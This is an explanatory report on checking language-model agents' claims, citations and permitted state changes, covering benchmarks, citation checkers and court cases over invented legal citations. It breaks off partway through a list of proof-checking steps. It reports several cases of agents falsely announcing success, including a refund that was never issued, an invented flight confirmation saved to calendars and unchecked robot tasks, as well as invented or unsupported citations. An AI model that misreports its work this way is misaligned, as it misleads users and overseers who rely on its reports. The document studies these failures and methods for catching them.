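# Checkable evidence for language model claims and limits on the state changes they can make

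## Statements, records and the world

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, it can answer a question or draft a letter. Companies also connect these models to databases, payment systems and machines, and engineers call a model that acts through such connections an agent. An agent makes factual claims, reports on its own work and changes records that other people rely on. People therefore need a way to check what it asserts, and its operators need a way to limit what it changes.

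A customer has returned a kettle to an online shop and asks the shop's support agent for a refund. A few seconds later, the agent writes, "Your refund has been issued." This small case shows most of the difficulty, and four things in it are easy to confuse.

- The *statement* is the sentence the customer reads.
- The *transcript* is the history the agent sees: the customer's request, the agent's own messages and actions, and whatever the shop's software returned.
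- The *recorded state* is what the shop's database holds at that moment. For this order, it either has a refund row or it doesn't.
- The *real-world state* is the set of facts outside the computer that the row describes, above all whether the money has reached the customer's account.

The customer cares about the money. The agent has no direct view of it, and no direct view of the database either.

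### How a tool-using agent works

Such an agent has three parts. The model produces text, the tools are ordinary functions that look things up or change them, and the runtime is a conventional program that sits between the model and the tools.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, and its retail half works much like the kettle shop. One of the retail tools processes a return and needs an order number, a list of items and a payment method. To use it, the model writes the tool's name and those three values. The runtime recognises this text as a call, runs the function against the database, and appends the result to the text the model has been reading. That result is the *receipt*. The model then writes another call or a message to the customer, and the loop repeats until the conversation ends.

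The model has received all its information about this order as text. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes this as the usual design, with tool outputs appended to the prompt and company policy supplied as written instructions. It also identifies a common failure in which the agent fetches the right record but later acts on a stale or garbled version of it.

### Three links, and how each one breaks

Three links connect the statement to the money. The *report link* joins the statement to the transcript, the *receipt link* joins the transcript to the recorded state, and the *world link* joins the recorded state to the real-world state. Any one of them can fail while the other two remain intact.

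| | Statement | Transcript | Database | Customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links hold | "Your refund has been issued" | Tool returned "success" | Refund row | Money arrived |
| Report link broken | "Your refund has been issued" | Tool returned an error | No refund row | No money |
| Receipt link broken | "Your refund has been issued" | Tool returned "success" | No refund row, because the database undid the change | No money |
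| World link broken | "Your refund has been issued" | Tool returned "success" | Refund row | No money, because the bank sent it back |

The customer reads the same sentence every time.

Breaks in the report link are well documented. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announces a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database has no record of one. Advani calls this error false success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case in which an agent booking flights clicked through a website, waited without capturing the resulting page, and then described a confirmation it had never seen. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The invented confirmation was now recorded in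 the calendar, where anyone who opened it would have taken it for evidence.

The receipt link can break without any mistake by the model. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, considers a request that reaches the server and takes effect, after which the reply gets lost on the way back. The agent sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if nothing had happened. Writing $O(s)$ for what the agent observes when the database is in state $s$,

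$$O(s_{\text{commit}}) = O(s_{\text{no-commit}}).$$

Trying again may pay the customer twice if the first payment went through, and giving up leaves the customer unpaid if it didn't. A more capable model can guess better, but it can't guarantee the right choice, because its text doesn't show whether the payment went through.

It is less clear how often receipts and databases disagree in ordinary use. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that an agent's history describes the stored data and "nothing enforces that the description is correct". But in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, all 72 successful writes they looked at had changed the database, so they had to create the mismatch themselves to study it. They found a different problem in their other test, where agents look up values and commit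 them to a grid. Agents declared 1,074 runs done, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts accurately confirmed that the agent had written a value, but that is little evidence that the value was right.

The payment company Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes how a refund's recorded status can differ from what the customer receives. For refunds where Stripe must first ask the customer for bank details, the status becomes "succeeded" when the money is expected to arrive. If the bank then returns the money, the status changes back to one that requires action. Customers generally see a refund as a credit 5 to 10 business days after the request, and a failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back. For some of that time, a shop's database may show a refund that the customer will never get. With bank debits, a customer may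 instead receive two credits for one purchase if their bank opens a dispute while the shop is issuing a refund.

Correcting the row afterwards doesn't necessarily undo what happened in the world. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, count payments and sent messages among the effects that often can't be literally undone, because the agent doesn't own what it changed. The shop can delete a refund row in a moment, but it may not be able to get the money back.

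### Claims, evidence and support

"Your refund has been issued" could mean that the shop has created a refund record, that it has instructed the bank, or that the money has reached your account. Each meaning must be checked against different facts. In this report, a *claim* is one statement specific enough for someone to check by itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, shows why specificity matters: a statement too vague to check is left out of the score, so a report can rate well by avoiding its hardest assertions.

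*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar unit, a sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was written. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies, but "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is.

*Evidence* is a document passage, data value, log entry or measurement that someone offers for a claim. It *supports* the claim if, assuming it is true, it is enough to establish the claim. To test for support, Rashkin and colleagues have a person judge whether a typical reader would accept "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence. For example, a passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the sentence that he was 25 when the album was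 released, even though the reader has to subtract to get his age.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave *truth* and the quality of the source out of their test, so a claim can be supported and still be false. Suppose a clerk enters another customer's refund against the kettle order. The agent reads the row and reports that the shop has refunded the kettle. That claim is false even though the row fully supports it. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when the agent announces the refund without looking anything up and a human colleague happens to have paid it that morning.

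"Enough to establish" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. *No Trace, No Claim* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model that asked a database which accounts were reachable from a given account. The database returned the first 100 of 343 rows and marked the result as truncated. The model counted the returned rows correctly and reported 100 reachable accounts, but those rows were not enough to establish the total.

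When the required evidence is missing, an agent can decline to assert the claim, which is called *abstention*. In one test of Zhang's system, a support check removed answers whose claims went beyond their evidence, cutting the total from 220 to 199. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point because a few of the removed answers were correct. Only 54.8% of the remaining 199 answers were correct. An answer can pass the check and still be wrong if the agent ran the wrong query and reported its result accurately.

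### Why fluency and confidence are not evidence

An agent's tone is poor evidence of whether it completed an action. A person who says "all done, the money is on its way" has usually done something, but a model produces such sentences because they are likely continuations of a customer-service conversation, whether or not the tool call worked. Advani found the same confident closing language in conversations where the action had failed.

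A model's stated confidence is only weak evidence that its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and then choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. Ratings on a scale of verbal labels scored between 0.53 and 0.65 across four models and two question sets, while the probabilities the models internally assigned to their answers scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The ratings did predict whether a model would later give its answer or say "I don't know", and this pattern also appeared in newer models that reason at length before answering.

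*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, the gap ran from near zero to as much as 60%. A stated confidence of 95% therefore gives at best weak information about the model and none about the bank.

### States and permitted changes

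Limiting what an agent changes, as opposed to checking what it asserts, requires a way to describe changes, and computer science has a standard one. A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the purpose requires. For the kettle order, the states paid, shipped, returned and refunded are enough. A *state transition* is a change from one recorded state to another, such as marking the order as refunded.

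A *transition system* consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state for each action in each state where that action is allowed. With the actions "ship", "take back" and "refund", the whole rule is

$$\delta(\text{paid}, \text{ship}) = \text{shipped}$$
$$\delta(\text{shipped}, \text{take back}) = \text{returned}$$
$$\delta(\text{returned}, \text{refund}) = \text{refunded}$$

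Four states and three actions make twelve combinations, and the rule allows three. The other nine include refunding a kettle that is still in the customer's kitchen and refunding the same kettle twice. (A real shop would need more, for instance a way to refund an order it hasn't shipped yet.)

A *precondition* is a condition that must be true before an action may run. Here the precondition of "refund" is that the order's state is "returned". The idea is much older than language models. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces it to STRIPS and PDDL, two formalisms for automated planning that describe an action by its requirements and effects. *ToolGate* (2026) uses a notation from program verification, $\{P\}\,t\,\{Q\}$, in which tool $t$ may run only if $P$ is true of the current state, and its result must then satisfy $Q$.

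In the retail policy of Yao and colleagues, an agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending" and exchange one only when it is "delivered". The exchange tool checks the status and returns an error if it is wrong. The software does not check several of the airline rules, and the policy warns the agent to make sure they apply. These rules hold only if the model follows its instructions.

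The same benchmark treats a database action as a mapping

$$(s, a) \mapsto (s', o),$$

from the current state and an action to a new state $s'$ and an observation $o$. The agent receives $o$. It never receives $s'$. The receipt link is the question of how much $o$ reveals about $s'$.

An *invariant* is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. For example, the shop never pays back more than the customer paid. The proof starts from "paid", where the shop has paid back nothing. Only "refund" sends money out, it sends exactly the purchase price, and it runs only from "returned". No action leads out of "refunded", so "refund" can't run again. When a system has more than a handful of states, people use a program to check its invariants. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models an agent's actions, budget and obligations as a system with 273 reachable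 states and checks five invariants in all of them, including that no tool call can run without a permission token. The checker also comes with five deliberately broken versions of the model and catches all five.

All of this concerns the recorded state, which can be wrong. If a warehouse worker scans an empty box as a returned kettle, the precondition for a refund becomes true in the database, and the refund goes through under the rules.

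### High stakes and assurance

If the mistake is about a kettle, somebody notices and the shop apologises. A use is *high-stakes* when a false claim or a wrong change can do serious harm that is hard to reverse. *Assurance* means justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use, based on evidence that other people can examine. An assurance case is a structured argument for that confidence.

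In medicine, the evidence an agent receives may be wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave imaging agents a false finding after they had committed to a reading. When the finding came as prose attributed to a person, the agents were right in the end in only 10 to 15% of cases. Where the contrast was widest, they dropped their own reading in 76.9% of eligible cases with the prose version, against 7.7% when the same finding arrived as tool output. The pilot was small, with 20 cases for each of four levels of model, and it can't separate the effect of the named person from the effect of the format. Still, an answer based on the false finding would have had support in the transcript even though the diagnosis was wrong.

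Suppose a law office's agent marks an appeal as filed because the court's website confirmed the upload. The clerk later rejects the document over a missing signature, but nobody updates the office's file, so it still shows the appeal as filed on the day the deadline passes.

*RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents, among them Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, at operating robots. An agent could carry out individual actions successfully but fail the task as a whole, and then report completion, usually without looking again. The camera images the agent had already received were often enough to reveal the failure. A fresh model shown only the final images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Telling the agents which of their actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of success only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

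## Attaching statements to documents and checking the support

Suppose the customer with the kettle asks whether the guarantee covers limescale. A careful agent would answer from the guarantee document and point to the clause it relied on. *Attribution* means linking a generated statement to a source, and a *citation* is the link that the reader sees. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on the subject in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. They counted 126 approaches that draw on outside documents while answering and 25 that rely on what the model learned in training.

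### How a statement gets its source

The most common method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to retrieve passages before writing. A search program compares the question with a store of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt, each with a number. The model then writes its answer and adds a passage number after each sentence. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the approaches using outside documents work this way. The method guarantees that the passages existed and were in the model's prompt, but not that the model used them or put the right number after the right sentence.

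In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model cites the wrong numbers because it mostly sees bracketed numbers in training as generic placeholders, only weakly linked to any particular document. They gave each number an internal representation averaged from the words of its document, then trained the model to pick the number that fits what it is writing. On ALCE, a 2023 set of tests that helped establish automatic citation scoring, their system beat the best earlier method by an average of 5.8% on citation quality and 17.4% on answer correctness.

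A system can also *search for support afterwards*. The model writes its answer, and a program then looks for a passage that agrees with each sentence. This can attach a source to a sentence that the model wrote from memory. A sound match shows that a supporting passage exists, but not where the sentence came from. Because the program searches for agreement, it may also miss passages that contradict the sentence.

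Quoting gives only a narrow guarantee. A program can compare a quotation with the source character by character and confirm that the words are there, but it can't confirm that the new sentence preserves their meaning. If a kettle's warranty says "nothing in this document covers limescale damage", an agent could tell the customer that the document "covers limescale damage" and still pass the check. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) avoids having the model retype source text. A program numbers every sentence in the source, and the model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects, along with a summary of them. The program then uses the numbers to look up the original words and discards any number it never assigned.

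The same idea works for data. In *symbolically grounded generation*, the model doesn't type a value at all. It writes a reference to a field, as in "We refunded {refund.amount} on {refund.date}", and an ordinary program fills in the values from the database. This guarantees that the printed amount equals the stored amount at the moment of filling, so the model can't swap two digits. But it can still choose the wrong field. If the shop kept back a return fee, {order.total} would produce a real number from the right order and tell the customer the wrong thing. The words around the field are also the model's own, and nothing in the mechanism separates "we refunded" from "we will refund". (For some claims about structured data, a program can go further and prove the whole sentence.)

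Most citations are still imprecise, so a reader who follows a link to a 90-page manual may have to search it for the supporting line. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite single sentences.

### Checking whether the source supports the statement

A checker has to split the text into claims, find the passage cited for each one, and decide whether that passage supports the claim.

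Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because one sentence often makes several. "The kettle has a two-year guarantee, which covers the heating element but not limescale" makes three claims, and the guarantee might support only two of them. Each claim must also make sense alone, so "which covers the heating element" has to become "the kettle's guarantee covers the heating element". A careless split can lose a condition such as "if the customer registers the product", so the checker judges a claim that the agent never made.

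The text of a report often leaves it unclear which sentences a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a report's formatting to match links to sentences. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the earlier uncited sentences in that passage. Models often cite this way, but if a model adds its own remark before the link, the program will check that remark against a source that was never meant to support it.

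To decide whether a source supports a claim, ALCE used a *natural language inference* model, a program trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Most newer work uses an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether another model's output is correct. Metropolitansky and Larson instruct their judge to answer "fully supported" only if a careful reader would naturally infer the whole claim from the source, without assumptions or outside knowledge. "Not fully supported" covers sources that contradict the claim, only weakly imply it, or don't mention it, so a claim with this verdict may still be true. A third verdict, "inconclusive", is for sources that are ambiguous or conflict with each other.

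Two scores summarise the results for a whole text. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their statement. If a report makes 10 statements of which 7 are supported, and has 12 citations of which 9 help, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$$

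Studies differ in how they score citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, has a judge decide whether each uncited sentence needed a source. A sentence that gives a number or a comparison needs one and scores zero for recall without it, while an introductory phrase doesn't count. For precision, a cited snippet passes if it supports "some key points" of the statement. This rule is lenient, so a precision of 0.75 under it is a weaker result than 0.75 under a stricter rule.

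Both scores are easy to change without improving the research. An agent that deletes its three unsupported statements raises recall to 1.0. One that adds five irrelevant links leaves recall at 0.70 and lowers precision to 9/17, or about 0.53. The scores also weight every statement equally, although the reader may be about to act on one of the three unsupported ones.

### What an imperfect checker does

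The effect of a checker's mistakes depends heavily on how many of the claims are unsupported. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims will correctly flag about 45 unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 95 supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
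| All claims | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 45 of the unsupported claims, misses 5 and wrongly flags 95 sound ones. Only about a third of its 140 flags are correct, so a person who reviews them will spend most of their time on sound claims and may soon stop looking carefully. Of the 860 claims that pass, only 5 (0.6%) are unsupported, compared with 5% before the check. The checker's flags are therefore unreliable, but it works fairly well as a filter if the operator can accept losing or re-examining 95 sound claims.

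If 400 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported instead, the same checker flags 420, and 360 of those flags are correct. But it passes 580 claims, 40 of which are unsupported, so the filtered text has a higher share of unsupported claims than the unfiltered text in the first case.

The errors also distort measurements. In the first example a researcher who trusts the flags would report that 14% of claims are unsupported, when the truth is 5%. If $p$ is the true share and $f$ is the flagged share, then

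$$f = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f - 0.1}{0.8} = \frac{0.14 - 0.1}{0.8} = 0.05.$$

This correction works only if the researcher knows the checker's error rates on the kind of text being checked. Estimating those rates requires a sample of claims labelled by people, and the samples in this field are often small.

### Tracing a claim through several steps

Many systems now take several steps to get from source to answer. One model summarises each document, another merges the summaries, and a third writes the answer, so an error can enter at any step. Comparing the final answer with the original documents may show that a claim has no support, but it won't show which step added it.

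Metropolitansky and Larson, both at Microsoft Research, built VeriTrail for this problem. It represents the workflow as a graph, in which each piece of text is a node and an arrow runs from each input to the text that a model made from it. The check runs backwards from the final answer:

1. A program splits the answer into claims and takes them one at a time.
2. It collects the texts that went directly into the answer, and a model selects the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false.
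3. A model gives a provisional verdict on the claim from this evidence.
4. If the verdict is "fully supported" or "inconclusive", the program moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. If it is "not fully supported", the program moves back to the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case the selection missed something.
5. The check ends when it has traced the evidence to the original documents or runs out of texts to examine. It also ends after a set number of failed verdicts in a row, which the user chooses.

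Microsoft's *VeriTrail* describes the system using two examples of answers about a collection of news articles. One answer stated that lawmakers had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the US. VeriTrail traced this claim through three layers of summaries to an article quoting a man named Stein, who mentioned a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. The verdict was "fully supported", though a strict reader might object that a bill about insulin in one state doesn't support a claim about diabetes supplies in the US. The other answer attributed slow car sales in China partly to the difficulty of repairing electric car batteries. An earlier summary had stated only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. The claim failed two checks in a row, and VeriTrail located the error in the last step.

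When VeriTrail confirms a claim, it gives the user the chain of sentences that leads back to the source. When it rejects a claim, it shows the last stage where the claim still had support, which is probably where the error entered. The program looks up the sentences in the chain by number, so they are real. Verdicts on intermediate texts are less direct because the judge reads a model's summary of the selected sentences. It reads full text only for the original documents.

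Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail by comparing its verdicts with human labels. They used 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles.

| Method | Books: flags that were right | Books: unsupported claims caught | News: flags that were right | News: unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, ends after 1 failed verdict | 44.1% | 86.5% | 55.1% | 89.8% |
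| VeriTrail, ends after 3 in a row | 75.6% | 70.8% | 84.5% | 55.9% |
| Retrieve 15 passages, then judge | 39.6% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| Give GPT-4.1 Mini as much source text as fits | 68.0% | 17.7% | 60.7% | 29.1% |

VeriTrail's three-verdict version scored 84.5 for books and 79.5 for news on a combined measure that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. The best rival method, which retrieves passages and judges them, scored 69.6 and 75.1. VeriTrail did better on both, but its lead on news was small.

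When the setting for failed verdicts is one, VeriTrail finds most of the unsupported claims, but more than half of its flags on books are false alarms, much as in the example of 1,000 claims. When the setting is three, most flags are right, but VeriTrail misses 44% of the unsupported claims about news. A publisher who wants nothing unsupported in print would choose one, and a developer looking for faults to fix would probably choose three. These results used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge, so a current model might miss fewer unsupported claims and raise fewer false alarms.

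Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, asked a similar question about *deep research* systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In these systems, a *searcher* summarises what it finds, a *researcher* turns the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. The team tested each agent's sentences only against the input that agent had received, which they assumed was correct. A judge first looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence counts as a *hallucination*. The judge then repeats the test using only the input passages that carry citations, and finally checks whether the sentence includes those citations.

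They applied this to three leading open-source systems, using 20 research questions and up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In a system called MS-Agent, for example, 0.9% of their sentences contained mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the researcher in 70.8%. The orchestrator's rate was lower, at 30.9%, but it was the origin of 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

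Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the sources. These two simple changes to an existing system raised recall by a modest 5 percentage points.

The checker gave exactly the same label as people for 76% of 50 test sentences. With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the mid-80s in percent. The differences between agents are too large for this uncertainty to explain. The 0.9% figure shows the checker raises few false alarms on simple summaries, but it may well raise more on text that combines many sources.

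### When the source does not exist

A citation can fail in four ways, and a check for one may miss the others. The crudest failure is citing a source that never existed.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often models cite hallucinated web links. Their program requested each cited page and, if it didn't load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. Across ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were hallucinated. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate, while OpenAI's had one of the lower ones, at 3.5%. Some links classed as hallucinated may have pointed to real pages that the archive never copied,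 which would make the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds for other reasons.

They also asked three models 2,177 expert-written questions from 32 fields and collected 168,021 links. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't load, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include both invented pages and real ones that had gone offline.

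This failure is largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave the models a small link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers. The share of links that the tool flagged as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, often because the site blocks automated visitors. The researchers tried a sample of these in a browser, and most were real.

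Courts now regularly see citations to cases that don't exist. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief. The brief twice cited a nonexistent case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, once with a quotation about the exclusion of evidence. The docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge reading the brief, had presided over.

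Robinson fined the lawyer who used ChatGPT $5,000. Two colleagues whose names were on the brief but who hadn't read it had to pay $3,000 each, and a local lawyer who read it without checking the citations had to pay $1,000. Robinson faulted the failure to verify, and wrote that using AI was not necessarily a violation. According to her order, fines in most similar cases had ranged from $500 to $31,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports heavier sanctions in New York, where a federal judge ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

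### When a real source does not support the claim

The same Kansas brief shows why checking that a cited source exists isn't enough. It cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, a real decision, to argue that courts may admit an expert's opinion even if the expert has partly misread the terms of the patent. But in that case the appeals court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on such a misreading. The brief also attributed a quotation to another real case, *United States v. Rodriguez-Felix*, that the case doesn't contain. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas noted that the brief's statement of the law was not incorrect, but the citation was still defective because a reader who opened the case would have found nothing to support the statement.

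In Delaware, a law firm made matters worse when it tried to correct similar faults in a brief. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, describes how opposing counsel pointed out invented citations and quotations, and the firm filed a corrected brief the next day. The correction removed quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision about using company money for personal benefit, for a general principle about the financial interests that company fiduciaries share with their companies. That principle isn't in the decision.

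A simple program could have caught the original error by searching *Perconti* for the quoted words. Once the quotation marks were gone, the program would have had no quotation to search for, and only a reader who understood the decision could have seen the problem.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. It did not penalize the firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with invented quotations and misstated rulings, then told the court it was a draft filed by mistake, without mentioning AI. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found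 that the prosecutor had knowingly breached the duty of candour by giving this explanation, and referred the matter for possible discipline.

Court cases can't show how common the problem is, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. Onweller and colleagues measured the rate for research agents. They gave 14 models questions from a pool of 130 and had each write a report with links. Their program fetched every cited page, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts it was cited for.

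| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Most of these models link to pages that are on topic, but about half of their cited statements lack support, so a reader who only checks that a few links lead somewhere sensible will be wrongly reassured. The test marks a statement as unsupported if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. The program also applies one link to several sentences, which may lower the scores, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the gap between being on topic and supporting the facts is too wide for the method alone to explain.

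More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Alternatively, longer searches may make the reports' claims more detailed and so harder to support.

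The clearest figure for medicine comes from SourceCheckup, a slightly older study. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that 50 to 90% of citations in long medical answers lacked full support from the source, as judged by people. The models have changed since then, but this finding and the dead links that Rao and colleagues counted in healthcare are still good reasons to open the source before acting on medical advice.

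### When the source supports the claim but is unreliable

A cited page can be real and say exactly what the model reports but still be a poor source. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to the discussion site Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other two models in that test. A Reddit comment that supports a claim word for word will pass every check described so far.

Eswaran and colleagues tested agents that analyse cryptocurrency markets. They check whether a claim has a citation, whether the citation supports it, and, as a separate requirement, whether the agent chose the right source among several that disagree. In their field the wrong source is often an outdated one. For example, a page may correctly report how much money a trading platform held last week, while the user wants to know how much it holds today.

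Even a good source may not settle whether a scientific claim is true. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 molecular biology claims from databases that experts maintain. One claim, which the experts reject, was that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. When given one abstract chosen by experts for each claim, the model matched the experts' view in 60.3% of cases. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, agreement fell to 52.2%.

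This doesn't mean that four in ten abstracts were wrong. Often the abstract lacked an explicit statement of support, and the model treated the absence of support as a refutation. A system that kept a running file of facts from many papers, and went on searching until a separate judge found the evidence sufficient, agreed with the experts on roughly 80% of the same claims. (What to do when the record itself is wrong is a larger problem.)

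### When the source came after the answer

A real, reliable citation can also support an answer that was produced without it. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund because the customer's message resembles messages from customers it has refused before. A program then searches the returns policy, finds a clause about limescale, and attaches it to the refusal. The clause supports the refusal but wasn't the reason for it, and the agent might have refused even if the policy had said the opposite.

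Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from the citation. A customer who wants to know what the guarantee covers can find out by reading the clause, no matter when the program found it. A manager trying to work out why the agent refused forty refunds last week would get a false explanation, and might rewrite the clause without changing the agent's behaviour.

Retrieving passages before writing makes this failure less likely, because the source is in the model's input, but a model can still answer from memory and then cite whichever retrieved passage happens to agree. Some methods try to recover the real origin of a sentence. Yu and colleagues describe systems that examine a model's internal activity after it has written the answer. This can trace influence in fine detail, but it needs a second round of computation and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial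 model usually don't have.

An outsider can run a simpler test by removing the cited passage and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the passage probably wasn't necessary. The result is ambiguous when two passages contain the same fact, because the model can use either one.

Hirsch and colleagues come closest to measuring the problem in working systems. One of their error types, *uncited input reliance*, covers sentences that match text the agent had read but didn't cite, when the material it did cite wasn't enough to support them. In these cases the agent probably relied on text that the reader can't see. The evidence is indirect, because their method compares texts and doesn't observe what influenced the model. The method also can't detect the problem in the refund example, where the attached clause does support the refusal.

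## Proof-checked answers from structured data

The last step in checking a citation is usually for a language model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. When the source is a table, a program can calculate many answers exactly, so the system can require a proof that the answer follows from the table. The proof has to pass whether the model worked out the answer or recalled it.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system of this kind called EG-VAR. It uses Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Mathematical proofs in Lean start from axioms, and EG-VAR adds facts that a tool has just read from a table.

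### One question, from table to proof

Someone asks "Which crater has the largest diameter?" about a table with a column of crater names and a column of diameters. Lean can't work with an English question, so the question first needs a *formalization*, a translation into a statement that a program can check. Slightly simplified, the statement to prove is

$$\text{there are a name } e \text{ and a value } v \text{ with } \text{Verified}\big(\text{Largest}(\text{diameter}, e, v)\big).$$

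To prove it, the model has to supply a particular name and value, along with verified evidence that the crater with that name has the largest diameter. The proof therefore contains the answer. With the formal question in place, the system takes six steps:

1. The model requests a calculation. It names the operation (find the largest value and its row), the column "diameter (km)", and the column that holds the names.
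2. An ordinary program runs the calculation and finds Cleopatra, with a diameter of 78 km. It issues this as an *attested value*, a record of the source, the query and the result. The model can use attested values in a proof but can't create them.
3. The program restates the result as two facts about cells. The largest value in the diameter column is 78, and the name cell in the same row contains "cleopatra".
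4. A rule written for this table says what those cells mean. If a row has the largest value in a column, and its name cell contains a certain name, then the crater with that name has the largest value. Ren calls such a rule a *lift*.
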